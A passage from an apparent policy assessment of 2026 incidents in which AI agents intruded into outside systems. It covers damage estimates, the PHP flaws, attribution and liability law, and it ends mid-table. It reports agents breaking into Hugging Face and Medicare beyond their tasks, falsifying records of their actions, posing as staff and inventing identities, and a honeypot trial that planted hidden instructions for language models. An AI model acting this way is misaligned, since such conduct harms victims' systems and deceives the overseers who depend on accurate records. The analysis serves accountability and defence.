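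The loss is $200,000 with all four lower values and $1.6 trillion with all four higher values. Neither extreme is a sensible forecast, partly because the inputs depend on one another. A weakness that 100,000 organisations share will mostly affect small ones, which lose less per day. Maersk lost about $30 million a day over the ten days it took to rebuild its systems, but few companies are that large.

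The formula also gives a loss of zero for an intrusion that only steals data, because the intrusion disrupts nobody. The victim would still have to investigate, replace credentials and perhaps compensate customers. The formula omits losses further down the supply chain too. If the fourfold amplification from NotPetya applied here, including those losses would raise the $1 billion to about $4 billion.

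### What hundreds of billions of dollars would require

Amodei (2026) gives the largest figure in this debate, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents taking over the internet could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", but he provides no calculation. A $300 billion loss, for example, would be thirty times the loss from NotPetya, or 300 times the worked estimate. Any one of the following would be enough to cause a loss that large.

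| Kind of loss | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Disruption of ordinary organisations | 1 million reached, 30% disrupted for ten days each, at $100,000 a day |
| Disruption of very large companies | About 7,000 lose $43 million each |
| Cleaning up hijacked devices | 1 billion devices, at $300 each |
| Disruption plus losses at customers | $75 billion in direct losses, amplified fourfold |

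The $43 million is roughly what the CrowdStrike failure cost each affected Fortune 500 company, if Parametrix is right that it disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500. But 7,000 companies is fourteen times the number on that list.

Cleaning up devices fits Amodei's scenario best, because he has in mind a persistent botnet, and hijacked devices usually keep working for their owners. But a billion devices would be more than a hundred times as many as the CrowdStrike update disabled, and owners of cheap ones might not bother to clean them. To reach his figure, the swarm would probably have to use the botnet to shut down something expensive.

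In a 2017 study, Cyence and the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that a single cyberattack could cause up to $121.4 billion in losses in an extreme scenario, more than the $108 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina (Fortune, 2017). Amodei's figure is above what insurers considered extreme nine years ago, but not absurdly far above it, and companies now rely more on shared suppliers. His figure is believable for a takeover of the internet or a long failure of several major providers. For most level 4 incidents, a range from hundreds of millions to about $10 billion fits the historical record better.

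The extreme case can still account for most of the expected loss, even if it is very unlikely. A 3–12% chance of a $1 billion incident is an expected loss of $30 million to $120 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $300 billion incident would add $300 million. Nobody knows whether one in a thousand is right, so an assessor should report the extreme case separately rather than include it in an average.

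### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two critical flaws in the programming language PHP tested how much damage a flaw in shared software can do. PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October, and PHP's *News Archive* (2026) warned that every installation serving web requests was at risk.

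AI helped to find the flaws. andmagazine's *Part 2* cites a report that the security firm Calif identified one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) says a person had decided where to look. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, has one full-time employee. It says people had known about the vulnerabilities since at least 2024 while work on a fix stalled, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026).

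Three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, even though the conditions for mass damage had looked close to ideal. Details had leaked two days before the planned release, and Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. The scanning company Censys counted more than 50 million exposed servers.

The main obstacle was that an attack has to fit the memory layout of each target's version of PHP, which an outsider cannot easily determine. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (2026) describes the best-documented campaign, in which people scanned about 19,000 firewalls, selected 240 as potentially vulnerable and broke into 24, along with one management server. That is about one in 800 of the firewalls scanned. Entering 19,000 in the formula as "organisations reached",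 let alone 50 million, would have greatly overestimated the loss.

Much of the disruption came from precautions. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline while staff installed the fix. The Australian Signals Directorate took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws. These shutdowns cost money even where nobody had attacked, so a credible report of uncontrolled AI agents on the internet could be expensive even if the agents did little.

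### Parallel agents against fast repairs

AI could remove the obstacle that limited the PHP attacks. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) reports that frontier models adapted the attack to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested failed. Hacktron is a security vendor, and its laboratory result may not hold on live servers. If it does, hundreds of agents could adapt the attack to hundreds of targets at once.

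Even so, a few hundred agents would take years to attack every vulnerable service. Suppose that 700 agents, about the number that attacked Hugging Face, each needed three hours per target and never failed. They would attack 5,600 targets a day. By comparison, owners updated about 4.3 million PHP services on each of the first two days after the fix. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that 32.5 million were still running vulnerable versions nearly a week after the fix. Attacking them all would take 700 agents about 16 years, and doing so in a month would take roughly 135,000 agents.

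Agents could go faster where a hosting company runs the same PHP build on thousands of servers, because one adapted attack might work on all of them. They could also attack only valuable targets. At 5,600 a day, they would reach the 10,000 organisations from the worked estimate in under two days.

Fast patching also protects only the owners who do it. The daily number of updates fell sharply after the first two days, and in mid-November Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) put the unpatched share at more than half. Censys probably overcounts unpatched servers, because it relies on the version number each server reports and some suppliers install a fix without changing that number. But Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) says nearly 73% of PHP installations run versions past the end of official support, which makes fixes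 harder to get. On 19 November the maintainers released another round of critical fixes. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* (2026) reports that the maintainers consider some of those flaws as dangerous as the October pair.

### What would limit the damage

A developer can switch off AI agents that run on computers it controls, unlike NotPetya, which carried everything it needed to spread. But that helps only if the developer notices the problem much sooner than OpenAI did in July, because an incident can do its damage quickly, as the CrowdStrike update did in 78 minutes.

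Stopping the agents doesn't repair the damage they have already done, and it may not remove what they left behind. Ordinary software, such as the malicious package that an Anthropic model published, doesn't need a model to keep running. If an agent released a self-copying program, the developer would immediately lose control of it.

Noisy activity also helps defenders, and volunteers found many of the agents of 2026 that way. But heavy traffic can itself cause a disruption, as it did at RubyGems.

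The most important limit on the damage is probably that the agent would not be trying to destroy anything. Most of NotPetya's cost came from destroyed data, and an agent trying to get information from a server usually needs the server to stay up. The CrowdStrike failure is the best argument against relying on this limit, because a single mistake in widely distributed software cost billions without any hostile aim. An agent with administrator access could make a similar mistake. A deletion like the one by Replit's coding agent would cost far more at a supplier with thousands of customers.

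### Why the 2026 cases cost so little

Amodei calls the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack minimal, and the formula gives the same result because there was one main victim and no outage. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI said the attack did not affect customer data, the product's functions or the service's availability. Nobody has published a figure for the remaining costs, which were staff time, investigation and new credentials. Medicare also had nothing to restore before its service could run.

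The losses stayed small mainly because the agents were looking for information, which they could get from a few systems without shutting any down. Alert people at Hugging Face and at the open-source project that AISI's agent targeted also helped.

That is reassuring about similar agents on similar tasks, but much less so about accidents or about agents whose tasks reward them for changing systems rather than reading them. At Hugging Face the agents had enough access to cause an outage. If a faulty change had spread from there to 10,000 organisations and disrupted a fifth of them for five days, the damage would have been $1 billion by the worked estimate.

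## Finding out which system did it and whether anyone directed it

Technical attribution means establishing whether the intruder was an AI agent, whose model and account it used, and whether a person directed it. The victim can often tell that it is dealing with an agent. Usually only a developer or a cloud company can identify the model, and hardly anyone can rule out a human order without the records of the agent's run.

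| Question | Evidence | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it an AI agent? | Speed, volume and variety of the attempts | The victim | Ordinary attack programs are fast too |
| | Notes and messages the intruder left | The victim, or any public website | People can write them, or have a model write them |
| Whose model and account? | Account names | The website where the account is | Anyone can invent a name or steal an account |
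| | Source of the traffic | The victim, cloud companies and relay services | The address may belong to a relay or an innocent customer |
| | Records of model use | The developer or cloud company | An open-weight model on private machines leaves none with its developer |
| Did a person direct it? | The instructions for the run | The developer or operator | An attacker can disguise an order as a test |
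| | Transcripts of reasoning and actions | The developer or operator | Reasoning can omit motives, and agents can falsify records |

### How Hugging Face's attacker got a name

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it already knew it was dealing with AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived machines. The company had AI models analyse its log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, and it advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

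Hugging Face did not know whose agents were involved. It suggested that they used either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. A developer was actually testing its own models with safeguards switched off. Both suggestions fit a criminal or a spy better than an accident, and the company reported the case to law enforcement. That interpretation was sensible at the time, but the case shows how investigators can miss the right explanation because it isn't among those they consider.

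After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI staff found an outside storage account that the agents had been using. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's internal package server.

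Some of these matches were stronger evidence than others. Some of the credentials the agents used were publicly available, so unrelated intruders could have found the same ones. The storage account belonged to someone whose own credential had leaked, and an investigator who stopped there would have blamed an innocent person. The server name was probably the best clue, because an outsider had little reason to know or use it.

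The conclusion that nobody ordered the attack rests on OpenAI's records, not on this evidence. Those records include the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, in which the agents gave their own reasons for joining in.

Outsiders have since found evidence that doesn't depend on either company's logs. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a threat-intelligence service had listed 544 items the agents left in two public repositories, and retrieved 510 of them. They cover less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign. Engineers at the startup Parse separately found nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created.

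Attribution is also harder when agents call on other AI models. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that the agents used other models, including early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who found only the Claude traffic might have blamed Anthropic or one of its customers.

### Names and traffic on the German wiki

Many of the agents on the wiki had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". These names were a good lead but weak evidence, because anyone can use any name and agents sometimes invent identities, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's July test.

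The researchers who found the wiki activity therefore checked the traffic. Of the roughly 17,000 edits, 98.5% came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. Within minutes of an edit, the page usually received visits from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. This was strong evidence that an OpenAI model was involved, but a customer could have been running it on rented Microsoft machines.

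Other details made it less likely that a customer was running the agents. The agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, which would have been an unusual and expensive project for an outsider. They also tried things that the filters on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked. On 21 June people began reading the pages from addresses registered to OpenAI, and the agents stopped the next day. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. The researchers had reached that conclusion without seeing any transcripts, though they could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested.

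Volunteers then used the wiki data to look for more sites. One told his own AI agent to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios. Others matched strings of data or looked for work on the same obscure questions, Reuters reports. The volunteers found many sites this way but few owners. They could read what the agents had posted but not see who was running them, according to Axios. The method will also get less reliable, because anyone who has read the published messages can imitate them.

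The attempt on the US Department of Education left better evidence. Cable and colleagues found a tag beginning with "oai", which pointed to OpenAI, in more than 10,000 of the requests, and 99.6% of those requests fitted one question from a public test of web research. Because Google had published the test, the question alone would not have shown who sent the requests.

Cable and colleagues were more cautious about the attempts on Library and Archives Canada. Those agents had sent requests through the same Portuguese web archive, looked for similarly obscure information and probed for weaknesses in similar ways, and the timing also matched. But other companies' agents could use the archive too, and similar training may give different developers' agents similar habits. The case is still best listed as "origin unknown".

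### Victims who had to be told

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October involving Trajectory Labs' agents. Epoch AI could not itself confirm which model the agents ran on, even with a decoy and hundreds of messages from them. The agents' statements about themselves were little help, since some were posing as Epoch AI staff. Google could presumably check its records of Trajectory Labs' account to verify the company's claim that the agents ran on Gemini.

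Services Australia had even less information. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September, about twelve weeks after the intrusion. This reversed the usual order of attribution, because OpenAI identified its own agent before telling the agency that there had been an intrusion. A victim in that position has no suspect until the developer finishes investigating.

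Finding out which system caused an incident, and whether anyone directed it, can take a long time. Arent, who attended a talk by two OpenAI researchers in August, noted that the company had reviewed more than 7 billion agent runs for the Hugging Face investigation. thezvi's *What Also Happened* quotes OpenAI's later rule for telling outsiders, which starts with cases where a model may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. An OpenAI spokesperson said the work would take months. In the meantime, the owner of a less seriously affected site may blame a criminal or a neighbouring country.

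### Telling an accident from an order

Investigators can't tell from an attack's speed whether anyone directed it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets, but Claude still worked "at speeds impossible for human operators", according to TAG24's *Tech giant Anthropic reveals Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks*.

An agent's sincere belief that it is taking part in a test is not much better evidence. The attackers in that campaign had told Claude that they were security professionals doing authorised work. Nobody meant to attack a real company in Irregular's misconfigured exercises, but four runs broke into one, and in two of those Claude took the company for part of a test, according to The Blaze. The agent's reasoning could therefore look much the same whether or not someone directed the attack.

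Directed and undirected incidents differ in who wrote the instructions and what that person knew. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its instructions gave the fictional company's name and the internal addresses where the model would find it. They did not tell the model to target the real website with that name. In a sense, a person at Irregular chose the name, but that person did not know it belonged to a real company, so the incident was undirected.

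Records that show someone gave an order may not show who that person was working for. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that Anthropic attributed the 2025 campaign to the Chinese government "with high confidence", that independent agencies had not confirmed this, and that the Chinese embassy called it "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute asked how Anthropic had identified the group as Chinese-backed. His question is fair because an account and its instructions seldom identify a government by themselves.

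### A worked example

An investigator can combine clues by using odds. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if no one directed the intrusion than if a person did. As a made-up example, suppose an investigator knows that an AI agent carried out the intrusion and starts with odds of 1 to 20 that no one directed it.

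| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that it was undirected | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| The intruder worked at machine speed | 1 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| The victim's logs contain names of a developer's test servers | 100 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| The developer's records show a matching run with no outside target in its instructions | 20 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Machine speed doesn't affect the odds, because directed agents are just as fast. The server names shift the odds a great deal only if the ratio of 100 is right, as it would be if the names appeared in half of all undirected intrusions and 0.5% of directed ones. Attackers may start planting such names once they learn that investigators look for them. If 5% of directed attacks then contained them, the ratio would fall to 10 and the odds after seeing the names would be only 1 to 2.

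The investigator also should not count a second server name from the same log as another factor of 100, because someone who planted the first could have planted the second too. The names also cannot rule out that an employee deliberately used the test servers for an attack. The instructions and the staff access records are better evidence on that.

### A state that blames a rogue AI

A government whose cyberattack is discovered could claim that an AI agent acted on its own. Since the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, that excuse no longer sounds absurd, as it would have in 2025. If others believed it, the government might avoid sanctions or retaliation.

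Investigators should ask anyone who makes this claim for the records of the run, including the instructions, account and time. OpenAI could produce such records for Hugging Face and let outsiders read some of them. A government running an open-weight model on its own machines could forge them, so copies that an independent party had stored before the accusation would be much stronger evidence.

The choice of victim is also useful evidence. A question about skin medicines in Victoria explains why an agent went to a Medicare statistics portal. It would be much harder to find one innocent task that explains break-ins at three defence ministries.

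### An accident that looks like a state attack

The opposite mistake could be more dangerous, because a government might retaliate against a country that had ordered nothing. If Hugging Face had been a foreign ministry, its staff would have known on 16 July that a large, capable group of AI agents had copied private data and credentials. They would have had no reason to suspect a test in California until they learned of it four days later.

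A ministry in that position can ask the major developers to search their records for its addresses and stolen credentials before it accuses anyone publicly. Asking takes little effort, but a quick "no" is weak evidence, because on 17 July OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the attack.

### The November outages

An outage can also be mistaken for an attack or the work of a rogue AI. On 13 November, a failure at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for nearly five hours. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that a router installation had set off around 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded a government communications system. Anyone who saw only that burst of traffic could have taken it for an attempt to swamp the network.

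L3Harris, the contractor, has since blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos*. Microsoft said its outage the day before had nothing to do with a cyberattack or AI agents. IBTimes UK found that neither officials nor the companies had reported any evidence of malicious AI.

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had reasonable grounds for doubting that the outages were attacks, since officials had seen no suspicious traffic and nobody had claimed responsibility. He did not explain how he reached his figure of 98%. He then said that the AI theory he had heard from an unnamed contact "kind of makes sense" because an attack was so unlikely. But evidence against an attack makes every other explanation more likely in proportion, so it doesn't favor AI over an ordinary fault, which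 is the most common cause of outages.

The contact had suggested that programs that write and repair their own code might be overwhelming older systems. That would be an accident, not an intrusion or attack by a rogue agent.

That week's outages were also less unusual than people thought. Rob Karas of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Mullin's department, had his team compare them with those of the previous 52 weeks. They were "up a little bit", he said in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). Several famous organisations had outages within a few days, and reporters and the public noticed.

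Second-hand reports made the evidence less reliable. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presents a theory that Mullin passed on as his own conclusion. It quotes him as saying that officials were *not* seeing "footprints" going in or out of the systems. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) quotes the same remark without the "not", which reverses its meaning. An investigator should listen to the recording before using either version.

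### The breaches at American agencies

In early December, The New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX, the free AI attack tool, to break into systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. If the report is right about the tool, a person almost certainly directed the intrusions, because a user has to give ARTEX a goal, but it is harder to say who that person was.

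A Chinese engineer released ARTEX, but anybody could download it, so its origin is weak evidence of who used it here. Microsoft has reported that a China-aligned group used it against hundreds of organisations. That makes Chinese involvement more plausible, though Gulf News points out that Microsoft's report does not show that the same group entered the American systems. The FBI's November alert does not connect ARTEX to these breaches or blame China for them.

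Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* reports that experts and officials found it unusual for so many breaches to succeed at once, and thought AI was making them easier. This would fit either a Chinese intelligence service with a new tool or several unrelated groups that started using the same free tool in the same months.

The political statements barely help establish whether China was involved. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation, but it would have done so whether or not the accusation was true. President Trump's reply, "We spy on China, they spy on us", was about espionage in general and doesn't confirm anything about these breaches. On the public evidence, Chinese state involvement is plausible but unconfirmed. The officials may have better evidence, but they have not published it.

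### Decoys, identifiers and records

A honeypot is a decoy server that looks like a real system and records attacks on it. In 2024, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a trial of honeypots designed to distinguish AI agents from ordinary attack programs. The honeypots contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow, and measured how quickly the visitor responded. The trial logged 8 possible AI agents in about 8 million attempts.

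This is one in a million, which is too few to prove much, because a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in a million would have produced about 8 false alarms. The trial also predates most of the agents in this assessment, so it is a poor guide to how common they are now. An agent looking for health statistics has no reason to visit a random decoy. Decoys are probably more useful once the owner of a real site has noticed something odd, as Epoch AI did. Even then, they can suggest that the visitor is an agent, but they can't show whose it is or who sent it.

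An agent identifier would help establish who owns an agent. Each request would carry a label naming the developer or operator and a run number that only they could look up. A digital signature would make the label hard to forge. OpenAI's published list of addresses for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool is a crude form of identifier, and it helped solve the wiki case.

The developer's network should attach the label outside the test environment, where the agent cannot remove it. The label can still get lost when an agent sends requests through somebody else's service or a stolen account, as the Hugging Face agents did. Criminals will not label their agents, and nobody can force a label onto an open-weight model running on private machines. Labels would therefore mostly speed up investigations of mistakes by honest companies, where a wrong accusation against a foreign state would be least deserved.

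Preserved records would help most, because they are the only one of these aids that can show whether a person gave an order. For each run, developers and cloud companies should record the instructions, actions, outgoing connections and account behind it. They should store these records where the agents cannot reach them, because some of the Hugging Face agents falsified records of their actions.

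How long companies keep their records also matters. The RubyGems, wiki, Department of Education and Medicare cases all became public more than 90 days after they began. A company that deleted its records after 90 days could have destroyed the evidence before the public, and in some cases the victim, knew about the incident. A year would be a safer minimum, although paying customers' records contain private information and would need strict limits on who may search them.

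Cleaning up can also destroy evidence. UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its test agents had left on the platform and to notify the people the agents had dealt with. Removal protects users, but someone should first make a dated copy of the material and give it to a party other than the one whose agent caused the incident.

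## Deciding which law applies and who is responsible

Even a complete record of an agent's run may not show that anyone committed a crime. A lawyer advising the victim has to work out whether a person or company broke the law, which country's courts could try the case, and whether a government is responsible too.

### Why hacking offences fit badly

Most hacking laws punish people who intentionally access a system knowing they have no right to. In Australia, the offence closest to the Medicare intrusion is section 478.1 of the *Criminal Code Act 1995* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel compilation). It covers "restricted data", meaning data protected by an access control. Parliament of Australia's *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets* summarises the offence as knowingly and intentionally causing unauthorised access or modification.

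Intent is much harder to prove than causation, because the Code counts any conduct that substantially contributes to the access, and launching the agent probably did. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, calls AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent is not a legal person, so in law it cannot have intent or knowledge, and the prosecutor has to prove that the person or company behind it had both. At Hugging Face, some agents wrote that they had no permission to touch the company's systems, but a court could not convict an agent on that evidence.

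American and British law have similar gaps.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove about a person |
|---|---|
| Australia, Criminal Code, section 478.1 | Intended the access and knew it was unauthorised |
| Australia, Criminal Code, section 477.1 | Knew the access was unauthorised and intended to commit or assist a serious offence |
| US, Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentionally accessed the computer without permission |
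| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intended to secure access and knew it was unauthorised |
| UK, Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Knew the act was unauthorised, and intended to impair a computer or was reckless about it |

Potts Lawyers' *Unauthorised Access, Modification Or Impairment With Intent To Commit A Serious Offence* sets out section 477.1, which fits the Medicare facts even less closely.

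Recklessness under section 3 of the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* concerns the harm from an act that the person already knows is unauthorised, so it would not seem to cover an operator who had no idea that an agent would touch a stranger's computer. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) points out that the section also covers "causing an act to be done", which might include launching an agent. The operator would still need to know that the act was unauthorised. Section 3ZA, which carries up to life imprisonment for the worst damage, has the same requirement of knowledge, even when the damage is catastrophic.

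According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the attack would probably have fallen under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a human had carried it out. Just Security notes that OpenAI never intended its models to attack other companies and had tried to contain them, which is close to a complete defence to a charge that requires intentional access.

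A company can commit these crimes too, but *Division 12*, an official guide from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, explains that for most offences a company can engage in conduct only through a "human agent". The Code does let a court attribute intention or knowledge to a company, for instance because its culture tolerated the offence. The department's *12.4 Negligence* describes a rule under which inadequate management, control or supervision can be evidence of corporate negligence. That rule fits what happened with OpenAI over the summer much better, but negligence is not enough for the hacking offences.

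A bolder prosecutor could also rely on section 5.2 of the Code, under which a person intends a result if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If a developer knew that its agents broke into a stranger's system once in a million runs, and then launched ten million runs, it would be aware that an intrusion was practically certain. No court appears to have considered this argument. OpenAI could reply that it did not know the rate in June, though that reply will be less convincing from the next developer.

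### Why no Australian police investigation had begun

The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime, although the government had set up a taskforce in September to consider whether one had occurred. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, Marles said the case "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would consider whether to refer the case to the police.

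Services Australia was the obvious party to report a crime, but a spokesperson would not tell Information Age whether it would. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. The most likely explanation is that the government expected a prosecution to fail and preferred to change the law. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales AI Institute thinks Australia should prosecute anyway and hold the company's officers to account. A test case would at least show how the courts interpret the current offences.

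### The proposed "failure to prevent" offence

The official review recommended considering a new offence that would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The idea comes from laws on corporate bribery and fraud. *Personal Responsibility, Corporate Liability and Criminality* (George, 2025) describes Australia's 2024 offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery and Britain's 2025 offence of failing to prevent fraud. Under both, a company is guilty if someone associated with it commits the crime to benefit the company or a client, unless the company had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent the crime. Official guidance lists the kinds of procedures that count, such as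 risk assessment, training and monitoring.

Applied to AI, the offence would make the trial focus on what the developer did beforehand rather than what someone intended. A prosecutor could ask who approved the Medicare agent's internet access and why nobody was watching. OpenAI's decision to let a run continue after the alert of 27 June would be relevant evidence in a case about Hugging Face. A careful developer would have a defence even if its agent did something nobody foresaw. The offence would also fill a gap that Mishcon de Reya sees in British law, which may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system able to cause harm.

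However, the bribery and fraud offences require a human to have committed a crime. An AI agent does not commit crimes, so Parliament would have to define "harmful conduct" from scratch. A definition that covered every out-of-scope request would criminalise developers whose agents merely annoyed a website's owner, while one that required serious damage would not have covered the Medicare incident. Edison adds in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the government has not yet decided how much knowledge or negligence a prosecutor would have to prove.

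The recommendation also mentions only the company that develops the model. Irregular's misconfigured tests and Trajectory Labs' order never to stop were failures by other parties, so a workable offence would have to cover operators and contractors too.

Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the threat of prosecution has not prevented much in cybersecurity so far. That may be true of criminals who expect never to face a court, but an AI developer has named executives, an address and a reputation to protect, so the threat may deter it more.

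The more serious worry is that companies would stop disclosing incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its own logs and told the victim, who had noticed nothing. If the same email could start a criminal case, a company's lawyers might advise it to search its logs less thoroughly. According to Head Topics, companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. Without that protection, the offence could easily reduce the number of known incidents more than the number of actual ones. With that protection and a clear list of reasonable steps, the offence would fit undirected incidents much better than the current law does. Criminal offences seldom apply to past conduct, so OpenAI would almost certainly not be charged with this one over the Medicare intrusion.

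### Compensation and duties to report

A victim who wants compensation rather than a conviction faces fewer obstacles. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the loss, but not that anyone intended the intrusion. Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even without knowing about them. HSF Kramer considers it untested whether courts would extend this rule to AI agents. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil says that OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an agent "very differently, at least for now".

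*Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) lists California's Assembly Bill 316 among the relevant laws. Under this law, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself in a civil case by saying that the system acted autonomously. A claimant still has to bring the case and prove the rest of it, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said that his company will not sue.

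Victims have their own legal duties, whether or not a human was behind the attack. European and British data protection law counts accidental access as a breach, and generally requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of one. HSF Kramer warns that the regulator will examine the victim's security as usual. A hospital accidentally breached by an AI agent could therefore face a penalty before the agent's developer does.

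### Which country may prosecute

More than one country can usually claim jurisdiction. Australia's computer offences cover conduct that takes place entirely abroad if the result occurs in Australia. British courts can act if either the accused or the affected computer was in the country. American law also protects foreign computers if their use affects American commerce or communications, so a prosecutor in California could in principle charge a Californian company over an incident affecting a server in Canberra.

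The main treaty on cybercrime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are parties, while China and Russia are not. Article 22 requires each party to have jurisdiction over offences committed on its territory and, with some exceptions, offences its nationals commit abroad. When several parties claim jurisdiction over a case, they consult, where appropriate, on who should prosecute.

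In the invented case of the hospital database, Kenya has the best claim to jurisdiction because the computer is there, followed by the United States, where the developer is. Ireland could argue that part of the conduct took place on the rented machines there. Singapore, which only relayed the traffic, and Brazil, whose firm only asked about medicine prices, have much weaker claims. Even if Kenya established jurisdiction, it could not extradite the developer, which is a company, and would find it hard to collect a fine if the developer had no assets in Kenya.

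### Obtaining records held abroad

Under the Budapest Convention, an investigator starts by asking the other country to have the records preserved for at least 60 days (Article 29), using the 24-hour contact point that each party runs (Article 35). This only stops anyone from deleting the records. To read them, the investigator has to send a formal request for mutual assistance (Article 31), and authorities in the other country then obtain the records under their own law, which can take months. Alternatively, the company can hand the records over voluntarily, as Article 32 allows. The Medicare case began roughly that way, when OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", according to Information Age.

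These powers exist to investigate crimes, which makes them hard to use when nobody directed the incident. Article 2 of the convention defines illegal access as an intentional act. If nobody had the required intent, the victim's police may have no offence to name in a request for records, but they need those records to find out what anybody intended. They would have to say honestly that they suspect a crime, which would have been true on the evidence Hugging Face had on 16 July.

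A failure-to-prevent offence would give Australian police a crime to investigate, but the United States has no equivalent, and a country can often refuse to help investigate conduct that is not a crime under its own law. Australian agencies can send orders directly to American service providers under an agreement between the two countries, but this is little use here because the agreement bars the agencies from targeting American companies.

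The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024, and it could bring in countries that have refused to join the Budapest system. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, so an adviser should check the current count before relying on it. Article 22 lets a state claim jurisdiction over an offence committed against the state itself, which would include an attack on a government portal. But the convention's illegal access offence also requires intent. For crimes the convention does not itself define, members must help one another collect electronic evidence only if the maximum sentence is at least four years in prison, so an offence punishable only by fining companies would not qualify.

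### When a state is responsible

Under international law, a state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as statements of customary law, the binding rules that develop from what states do and accept as law.

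The articles contain four main ways conduct can count as a state's. Much depends on who runs the agent. AISI, whose own test agents acted against real people and organisations in July, is a government body, unlike OpenAI.

| Basis | OpenAI's agent at Medicare | AISI's agents in July |
|---|---|---|
| Organ of the state (Article 4) | No, OpenAI is a private company | Yes, AISI is part of a government department |
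| Public powers delegated by law (Article 5) | No, training a model is not a public power | Not needed |
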